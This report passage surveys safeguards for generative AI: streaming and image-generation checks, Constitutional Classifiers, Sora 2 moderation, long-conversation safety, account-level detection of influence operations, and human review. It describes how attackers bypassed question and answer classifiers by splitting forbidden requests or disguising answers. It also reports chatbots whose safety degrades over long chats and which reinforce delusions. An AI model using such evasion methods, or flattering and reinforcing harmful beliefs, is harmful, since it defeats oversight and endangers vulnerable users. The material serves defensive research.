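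A checker trained on complete responses performs badly when it runs during generation. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to classify complete responses. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it checked them once complete, and 36.8% when it ran after every new token. The researchers point out that the model had never learned to judge unfinished text. The number of checks probably matters too, because a response of a few hundred tokens gives the model a few hundred chances to raise a false alarm.

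Li, Sheng and colleagues then built the Streaming Content Monitor, which is trained on labels for individual words as well as whole responses. It stops a response once it has classified a set number of tokens as harmful. Raising that number increased precision from about 84% to 98%, but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. At the best setting, the largest version caught 97% of harmful responses and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, it stopped a harmful response after 18% of its tokens.

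The word labels are crude, however, because a language model picked out the harmful sentences and the researchers then labelled the main nouns, verbs and similar words in those sentences as harmful. The test responses came from the same collection as the training examples, so the monitor may do worse on other material. Harmful words were also spread fairly evenly through the responses, so some would often have reached the user before the monitor intervened.

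Developers have to decide what a streaming check should learn to detect. Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen family, learns to find the first point at which a response has become unsafe. Its training examples treat everything before that point as safe, even if the next few words are bound to be harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a check called StreamGuard to forecast harm instead. For each partial text in the training data, they had other language models write several possible continuations. A safety model gave each completed text a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful), and the average became StreamGuard's target:

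target = (s1 + s2 + … + sM) / M,

where M is the number of continuations and each s is one score. The main version used 16 continuations, four from each of four models. Suppose that an answer about a neighbour's burglar alarm has reached the words "To switch it off without the code, start by". If 12 of the 16 continuations explain how to defeat the alarm and 4 suggest calling the manufacturer, the target is 0.75, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. A response that has only reached the word "The" could go almost anywhere, so its target is usually much lower.

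The sampling takes place only during training. In use, StreamGuard predicts the average directly from the text so far. The streaming checks that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than the generator took to write its next token. Anthropic also trains its Constitutional Classifiers on partial responses, but labels every part according to how the response actually ended.

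Kavumba and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter versions of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 harmful responses. They counted a detection as on time if it came before the end of the sentence the test's makers had marked as harmful.

| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the responses, and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64. StreamGuard missed fewer without raising more false alarms. On a separate set of harmless responses that resembled harmful ones, it wrongly flagged 4.5%, compared with 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Even when a detection counted as "on time", a user could already have read most of the harmful sentence.

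In 91% of the 813 examples, the marked sentence was the first one in the response. StreamGuard also reads the user's prompt, so it could do well on these examples by recognising a harmful request and an answer that starts to comply. Only about 73 responses became harmful later, so the test provides little evidence about long answers that become harmful only after the first page, where a streaming check would add the most to a prompt-layer check.

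For overall accuracy, Kavumba and colleagues use F1, which combines precision p and recall r into one number:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

Averaged over six sets of responses, StreamGuard had an F1 of 81.9% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 80.4%. For comparison, a checker with 90% precision and 75% recall has an F1 of about 82%. A version of Qwen3Guard that evaluates only the complete response scored 83.6%, so waiting for the end still gives slightly better results. StreamGuard's performance may also come partly from Qwen3Guard, because a Qwen3Guard model scored the continuations used to train it. If that model consistently misses some kind of harm, StreamGuard will probably miss it too.

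A developer can make the forecast more cautious by using the worst continuation as the target instead of the average. In the tests, this raised on-time detections to 95.1% and cut misses to 3.8%, but it also raised false alarms on the harmless look-alikes from 4.5% to 6.8% and lowered the average F1 to 79.0.

### Stopping a picture before it is finished

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise step by step, so a check can run partway through. The image is still blurred and noisy at that point, and classifiers trained on finished images perform poorly on it.

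FlowGuard gives its classifier a rough preview of the unfinished picture (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *FLOWGUARD*). Most modern generators work on a compressed version of the picture and use a large decoder to turn it into pixels at the end. Running that decoder during generation would be slow, so FlowGuard replaces it with a simple linear formula, which can be fitted with as few as 100 examples and produces a small but recognisable image. FlowGuard then filters out fine-grained noise and passes the preview to the classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on nearly finished pictures first and gradually moved to noisier ones.

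FlowGuard, tested after 20 of 50 generation steps, had an F1 between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five generators used in training and between 0.74 and 0.88 on four others. On two of those four, it caught only about 65% of the unsafe pictures. An ordinary classifier flagged every preview, harmful or not, but still had an F1 of about 0.67 on several generators because half of the pictures were harmful. F1 scores from test sets with so many harmful items are a poor guide to how a check would perform on ordinary traffic.

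Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, present CSTI, a method that checks a picture during generation without needing a preview. At each step, many diffusion models make one calculation with the user's prompt and another without it, and use the difference to push the picture towards what the user asked for. CSTI measures the difference between the model's activations in the two calculations at steps 5, 10 and 15. A simple linear classifier then uses a summary of these measurements to decide, after step 15 of 50, whether to continue. Each classifier needed only 144 examples of the unwanted content and 256 harmless examples, but every combination of generator and type of content needs its own classifier.

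Li, Wu and colleagues tested CSTI on five generators with collections of unsafe prompts, many of them written to get past safeguards. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly stopped 5% of harmless prompts. CSTI caught an average of 92% to 96% of the unsafe inputs, depending on the generator. Three detectors that read only the prompt caught 25% to 43%. Of three other methods that work during generation, two caught 76% to 91% and one caught 43% to 60%. So a picture contains useful evidence well before it is finished, and that evidence is harder to disguise than the wording of a prompt.

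The tests covered only nudity and violence, which are visible in a picture, so they are not evidence that results would be similar for false claims or misleading charts. Results varied even within nudity and violence, and CSTI caught only 78% of one collection of prompts on one generator. CSTI also aims to stop risky requests whether or not they would have produced a harmful picture, so its recall doesn't measure the share of harmful pictures it would prevent.

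A false positive rate of 5% would be far too high for most services. At that rate, if 1,000 of a million requests were harmful and CSTI caught 950 of them, fewer than 2% of the requests it stopped would be harmful. On harmless prompts chosen to resemble unsafe ones, CSTI stopped 5.3% with one generator and 8.3% with another, even after the researchers had adapted it to such prompts. A service could choose a threshold that stops fewer harmless requests, but it would then catch fewer harmful ones too.

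CSTI reduced generation time by 61% to 72% for the pictures it stopped early. With the slowest generator, a stopped picture took about 23 seconds instead of 62. But in the example with a million requests, the 950 correct stops would save only about 0.06% of the service's total generation time. The saving would matter more for a service under heavy attack, or for long videos, which take much more computation to generate than a picture.

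Like a prompt-layer check, a check during generation is usually worth adding only if it catches what other checks miss. The CSTI study doesn't show whether CSTI does, because none of the six detectors it was compared with examined the finished picture. CSTI and FlowGuard also need access to the inside of a diffusion model, so a shop that buys pictures from an outside service can't install them. They wouldn't work unchanged on other types of generator, such as the one OpenAI launched in March 2025.

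### Harm that early checks cannot see

Some harmful outputs come from harmless requests. The collection that Li, Sheng and colleagues built for their streaming monitor contains 10,314 responses to harmless prompts, of which 160 are harmful. Even a perfect prompt-layer check would have let all 160 through. The researchers selected the material for training a detector, so this 1.6% share is not a rate for ordinary use.

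The car seat advertisement would get through these checks as well. It requires no dangerous knowledge that a developer could filter out of the training data, and a detector for nudity or violence would find neither halfway through generation.

Other outputs become harmful only when their parts are combined. In tests of Google's probes, the preferred design missed 26% of attacks whose purpose emerged over several messages, three times the share it missed for short requests. StreamGuard's forecasts have a related weakness. If only one in 50 likely continuations is harmful, its target is at most 0.02, which gives no grounds for intervening until the text takes that turn.

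Omissions are even harder for a streaming check to catch. Suppose a model summarises a medicine's leaflet and gives all the doses correctly, but leaves out the warning for pregnant women. Every sentence is true, and the warning could still come in the next one, so the check cannot detect the omission until the summary ends. By then the user has read it.

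## Automated checks of finished outputs and patterns of use

An output-layer check can compare a finished summary of a medicine's leaflet with the leaflet itself and find that the summary omits the warning for pregnant women. The problems a check can catch depend on its unit of review, which is how much it examines at once. The unit can be one item, a question with its answer, a whole conversation, or everything an account does.

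### One picture or text

The simplest check looks for copies of pictures already known to be illegal. Child-protection organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children keep lists of hashes of these pictures, which are short strings of digits that software computes from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so image-matching systems use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture.

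To compute a basic perceptual hash, software shrinks a picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their 64 digits differ. It might report a match if five or fewer differ. A company needs only the hashes of illegal pictures for this, not the pictures.

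Hash matching can't recognise a newly generated picture, because no earlier copy exists. It works best on pictures that users upload for editing and on generated pictures that investigators have already found and listed.

A classifier can score new material, and the service blocks items that score above a chosen threshold. A service with a threshold of 0.6 would block a picture that scores 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one with a threshold of 0.8 would show it. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had shown some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was, and said it was adjusting its thresholds.

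A reasoning model can also apply a written policy to an item by working out which rule is relevant and whether an exception covers it. This helps when context determines whether content is acceptable, as with a threat quoted in a news report. The model needs more computing power than a small classifier, and it still can't use facts it doesn't have, such as the car seat's age limit.

### Frames, speech and scenes in Sora 2

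OpenAI used both classifiers and a reasoning model for Sora 2, which generated video with sound. The company launched it on 30 September 2025 and closed the app and website on 26 April 2026. Developer access was due to end on 24 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) links the closure to a shortage of computing power.

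OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks on the prompt and then on the video's frames, a transcript of its speech and written descriptions of its scenes. Each can reveal something the others miss. Suppose a clip shows a woman in a bank's uniform talking to the camera. Every frame is harmless, and only the transcript shows that she is telling viewers to move their savings to a fraudster's account. If another clip shows someone pouring bleach into a cup and a child later drinking from it, a description of the whole scene would reveal the danger, though no single frame would.

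Checking more frames also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless frames and its errors were independent, checking 20 frames per clip would wrongly stop about 2% of harmless clips. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to produce the same errors.

OpenAI tested the system with thousands of hostile prompts. It ran them through a version of Sora 2 trained to comply with every request, so that the results would reflect the checks and not the model's own refusals.

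| Policy area | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The self-harm checks caught the most and also made the most mistakes, which is consistent with a low threshold. The harmless videos also came from red-team prompts, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary users. The card gives only combined results, so readers can't tell how much the transcripts or scene descriptions added to the checks on frames.

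OpenAI also applied stricter thresholds to users who might be under 18 and to videos in Sora's public feed, so the same video could be acceptable for one audience and not for another. A classifier can recognise a real person's face, but the video alone doesn't show whether that person agreed to appear. To address this, Sora 2 blocked depictions of real people unless they had opted in.

### A question together with its answer

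The answer "Yes, just tighten the straps" is harmless by itself but dangerous if a parent asked whether a newborn can ride in a toddler's car seat. An output-layer check that reads only the answer would pass it, and a prompt-layer check would have no reason to block the question.

Attackers have exploited this gap. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, used one classifier for the question and another for the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two general ways around them. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, or have the model disguise its answer so that the meaning was clear only alongside the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from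 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with another. The variation worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

The researchers' first solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the question and then checks the answer in the context of the question, in batches of tokens, as the model writes it. It is therefore both a streaming check and a check on the exchange. It increased the computation needed for checking by 50%, so the researchers then added a classifier that uses less computation to decide which exchanges needed the exchange classifier.

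In the final system, a probe on Claude's activations does this sorting at almost no cost. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from a small Claude model. The decision then depends on both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the classifier share fewer errors than two separate classifiers do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the probe picks up signals that the outside classifiers miss.

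Training the probe posed a problem, because each training label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge it token by token. Suppose that two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm for that paragraph. The researchers instead averaged scores over 16 tokens and gave each position in the exchange a weight:

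weight at position t = e^(z_t) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_T)),

where z is the averaged score and T is the last position. (The shortest exchanges, and the first positions of longer ones, need slightly different treatment.) A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can then give the harmless paragraph a low score at little penalty, but pays heavily for a confident alarm in an exchange that stays harmless.

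Red teamers tested each version by looking for a single method that would extract answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability when an attack extracted answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Cost of checking, compared with the older design | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic flagged |
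|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of red teaming, nobody found a way to make the final system answer all eight questions at that level of detail. However, red teamers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is too few for a precise comparison. At the older design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. That is better evidence for reading the question and answer together, although the systems guarded different models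 and the rules of the red-teaming programme changed along the way. Expert red teamers outside the programme broke the third system completely, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The added computation and the false positive rate are more certain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation, down from 23.7% for the original system. For a month from 1 December 2025, the final system assessed real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its verdicts. For every million requests, the probe would have passed about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system would have refused about 500 (0.05%). Some of those 500 may have been real attacks, so 0.05% is close to an upper limit on the false positive rate.

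Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals, which is correct against the original system's 0.38%. Compared with the researchers' own version of the older design, which flagged only 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The final system also flagged slightly more than the two systems developed just before it, and its main advantage over them is that it costs less to run.

### Safeguards in long conversations

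Some harm builds up over many exchanges, none of which would justify a block. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes this pattern of gradual reinforcement. For example, it is harmless to agree once that a coincidence is striking, but agreeing fifty times with someone who believes that strangers are sending them signals may strengthen a delusion.

The model's own safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later. It explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long exchanges.

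Anthropic published figures for several Claude models in late 2025. The table shows how often they responded appropriately in tests about suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

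The three models performed almost identically on single messages, but over several turns Opus 4.1 failed about three times as often as Opus 4.5. The conversation test also checked whether Claude asked useful questions and offered help without being overbearing, so length doesn't explain the whole drop in performance. Taking over a conversation is also hard because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

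Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of chat length more directly in *DelusionEval*. They took real chats from 18 people who had reported delusions or other psychological harm, replayed each chat up to one of the user's messages, and scored a newer model's reply. When they added 350 more of the earlier messages before the same passage, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

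Longer histories may contain more bad replies for the model to copy, so the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. An extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of attempts to discourage harm by about 4 points, but had no clear effect on flattery or on actively helping with harm.

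The absolute rates in *DelusionEval* are weak evidence about ordinary chats, because the researchers picked passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. The scoring model was also imperfect; in earlier work, its scores matched human judgments 78% of the time.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that the latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave results for the same update on other tests. Safe replies rose from 27% to 93% where users showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 81% to 89% where they sought instructions for self-harm. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the starting rates were low by design.

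These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Moore and colleagues, who found that the later GPT-5.4 tried to discourage harm in only 63% of the relevant replies but actively helped with harm in fewer than 1%. OpenAI's published comparison of long conversations was about users asking for instructions, and a model can reliably withhold instructions while often failing to talk someone out of using them. A check for forbidden content alone would miss that failure.

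Tests that end after the first reply can miss large differences in how chatbots behave later. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 public chatbots in September 2026. In 99.7% of them, the first reply to a mention of suicidal thoughts recommended outside help. The scripted user then declined it up to ten times. On average, one chatbot stopped recommending help almost immediately, while another continued through 9.9 refusals. The study doesn't show which approach is better for the user, since repeating a hotline number ten times could drive someone away.

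A check that reads the whole conversation can respond without blocking anything. On Claude.ai, a classifier shows a banner with helplines when it detects signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a method that also works across separate chats. A model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. If someone mentions on Monday that they want to hurt a colleague and asks on Thursday for that colleague's travel plans, ChatGPT could then answer more cautiously.

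With these notes and further training, the rate of safe responses across several chats rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long chats, it rose by 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, and a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The figures are therefore evidence of progress, but readers can't tell from them how many unsafe answers remain.

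### An account's whole activity

Some harmful projects consist almost entirely of requests that honest users also make, such as polishing an article, drafting an email to an editor or writing a comment about foreign policy. Companies find such projects by offline review, in which software and investigators examine stored activity after the user has received the outputs. If they find a violation, they can suspend the account. OpenAI (2025) says its investigations focus on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated uses of a model.

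OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two such cases, an Iranian campaign and a Russian one. The company banned accounts linked to both. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles about the US-Iran conflict to online publications. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches. About a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 articles under the false names.

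A check on any one of those articles might have found nothing wrong, because the deception was about who had written it and why, which a classifier couldn't determine from the text. An editor who receives one pitch has no obvious reason to connect its author to the other six, but a company that can see the same group of accounts writing under all seven names can spot what looks like a campaign.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what it published was original work by local staff who apparently didn't know who employed them, so even a perfect check on ChatGPT's outputs would have missed most of it. The operators did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that such fakes were a minority of the work. The operators mostly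 used their accounts to write progress reports for their superiors.

The progress reports were harmless in themselves, but they described the campaign to the company that was looking for it. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the operators caught. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar mix of uses in another group of accounts, which were used to write social media posts, to request code for automating logins and to polish work reports.

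Investigators can't assume such reports are true, because some of the Russian operators claimed credit for events they hadn't caused. OpenAI therefore had to look for evidence outside its own records, and in one case it found a real effect. The operators wrote that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After the Polish press picked up the story, a member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

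Closing an account doesn't undo any of this. When NPR published its story, the posts by one of the invented journalists were still up on Daily Kos, an American news site that lets anyone post in its community section. The operators in both campaigns had already used VPNs, which hide a user's location, and banning their known accounts doesn't stop them from opening new ones.

### What a wider view costs

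Checks that cover more material tend to come later. An output-layer check can stop a picture before anyone sees it, but a check on a conversation works only once there are enough messages to show a pattern, and by then the user has read the earlier replies. The earliest Iranian article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, fifteen months before the company announced the bans.

Checks on patterns of use require a company to keep and connect more of what people write. Many users tell chatbots things they would tell few other people, and a false alarm can expose those messages to a stranger. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a check on a million users caught 95% of those people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would find 1,425 people at risk and flag 9,985 others, so about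 seven in eight alarms would be false.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. A banner with a helpline number is a small intrusion for the 9,985. Having an employee read their conversations is a much larger one, and a visit from the police could be dangerous. OpenAI made this kind of distinction in its 2025 policy. A small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer an imminent threat to the police. The company didn't refer cases of self-harm, citing privacy.

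A company can also limit what it keeps from users' chats. OpenAI stores its safety notes only for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. A short note reveals less than a full transcript, but it can be wrong. In OpenAI's own tests, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an innocent question in a later chat as a warning sign.

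When harm is visible in a single item or exchange, a narrow check is usually better because it acts sooner and needs less personal information. Reviewing an account's history is easier to justify when no single output would reveal the harm, such as when seven fake journalist personas are run from the same group of accounts.

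## People approving content at the end

Automated checks leave some decisions to an approver, the person who decides whether a finished item goes out. An approver may know things that the software doesn't. For example, someone who has bought a car seat might notice that a newborn shouldn't be in a seat made for toddlers. Approvers can also judge whether a joke will offend a particular audience, or whether a regulator would uphold a complaint about a claim.

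Platforms still rely heavily on human judgment. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study about protecting moderators' mental health, cites a 2024 report by the social network X showing that software alone handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech, while the vast majority needed a human moderator.

An approver can also be held responsible for the content. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, puts this responsibility on authors. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" of this, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The threat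 of suspension gives authors a reason to check their papers but doesn't improve their ability to find mistakes.

### Rare harms are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in a 2005 study of visual search. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms and road hazards. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports it even for serious hazards.

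Harmful content can be rarer than the targets in most of these experiments. Three or four in every thousand women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The share of travel advertisements that probably broke the British rules on environmental claims was at most a fifth of that.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the proportion in advance.

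Taking a majority vote among several students made the misses slightly more frequent. If each person is right about a cancerous cell with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three people make independent errors, their majority vote catches more than each would alone when each catches more than half, and less when each catches less than half. Three people who each catch 70% of cancerous cells would catch 78% by majority vote, but three who each catch 48.9% would catch only 48.4%.

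People can look at a target and still miss it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched displays of 24 letters for a rare T or O. Under ordinary conditions, the students found 68.0% of the targets. They never looked at another 17.8%, and they looked at the remaining 14% or so without recognising them. An approver might similarly read a false claim without realising it is false.

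In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones.

Psychologists call the fall in performance during a long watch the vigilance decrement. The classic vigilance experiments used brief signals, but someone checking a picture can keep looking until they are ready to move on, so the decline may be smaller for approvers. Long shifts and large queues are still a risk, because heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment, according to research cited in *Power Echoes* (2026).

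### Undue trust in a machine's verdict

Many approvers see an automated assessment before they give their own. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this bias can make people act on wrong advice and overlook problems that the system failed to flag. Its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions.

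In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Participants judged about two-thirds of these seven correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure.

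Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so more errors got through. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect. People with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did.

Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that couldn't be recognised without understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. An approver may likewise notice a misspelt caption more easily than a claim that breaks the advertising code.

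Every participant saw the supposed AI's answers, so the experiment can't separate errors caused by trust in the machine from errors caused by the task's difficulty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two earlier studies that tested the effect of a machine's advice more directly. Green and Chen (2019) had people make decisions from pretrial case files, with or without a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

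Human review can also improve AI-written text considerably. The review *For the record*, which covers software that drafts notes of medical appointments, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those drafts, so the reviewers had good reason to expect them. Omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

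AI can help people by criticising their work. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) describes an experiment modelled on Community Notes, X's system for letting users add context to misleading posts. People revised their notes after receiving AI feedback, and evaluations from a second experiment with 1,354 participants showed that the notes had improved. This shows that people wrote better notes with AI than without it, but not that they wrote better notes than AI would alone. The feedback may have helped because it gave people objections to consider instead of a verdict to accept.

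Approvers can't reliably tell whether a picture is real, even with experience and effort. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* found that people have this problem even with faces they know. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of research on how people look at such material, found that people have more difficulty as the material becomes more realistic. If a picture's origin affects whether it should be released, someone has to record it earlier in production.

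### How many reviewers it would take

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported in September that people were creating more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. The number of full-time reviewers needed to look at all of them is

reviewers = images per week × seconds per image / (3,600 × working hours per week).

Reviewing 3 billion images a week at ten seconds each would take about 208,000 people working 40 hours a week. The 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reported in November would take about 278,000. These figures don't allow for breaks, holidays or having a second person check an image.

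Ten seconds is also very little time. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. At 48 seconds per image, 3 billion images would take a million reviewers. *For the record* covers simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-written note.

A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each image would see 14,400 in a 40-hour week. If one image in 10,000 were harmful, only one or two of the week's images would be harmful, and they would be easy to miss among so many harmless ones.

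### Sampling and routing by risk

Reviewing a sample takes far less work than reviewing every item. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used AI to help write 7,545 clinic notes over two months. They evaluated 356 of the notes (4.7%) for errors such as omissions and invented details, and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

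Reviewing a random sample can show how often errors occur, but it doesn't stop errors in the items that nobody reads. It also provides little information about rare errors. If a random sample of n items contains no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So even if a sample of 356 notes contained no harmful ones, the rate could still be about 0.8%, or some 60 harmful notes among the 7,545.

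Risk routing sends people the items that are most likely to be harmful, or that would do the most damage. If one in 10,000 of the 3 billion images is harmful, an automated check with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would send people about 30 million images a week, enough work for about 2,100 reviewers at ten seconds each. About one in 100 of those images would be harmful, which should make reviewers more alert, but people in the 2005 study still missed 30% of targets at that rate.

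Routing works well only if the system can identify its own likely mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. The second probably needed less review because it gave better signals about which of its answers were wrong.

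People who review only flagged items never see what the AI missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI detected a relatively low share of payment errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also reviewed unflagged cases in the ordinary way. Even when the AI found every error it was assumed capable of detecting, more jurisdictions reached the target with the combined approach (27) than with flagged cases alone (21).

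In the simulation, flagged cases received no further review after a person had dealt with the flag, so the combined approach was more vulnerable to a reviewer failing to correct a flagged error than to the AI missing one. A service that combines routing with sampling would benefit from including items that reviewers have already approved in its sample.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

A publisher can also reduce the number of items that reach its reviewers. arXiv first cracked down on review articles and opinion pieces in computer science, which AI had made especially quick to write, as 404 Media reported. SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was partly meant to ease pressure on moderators.

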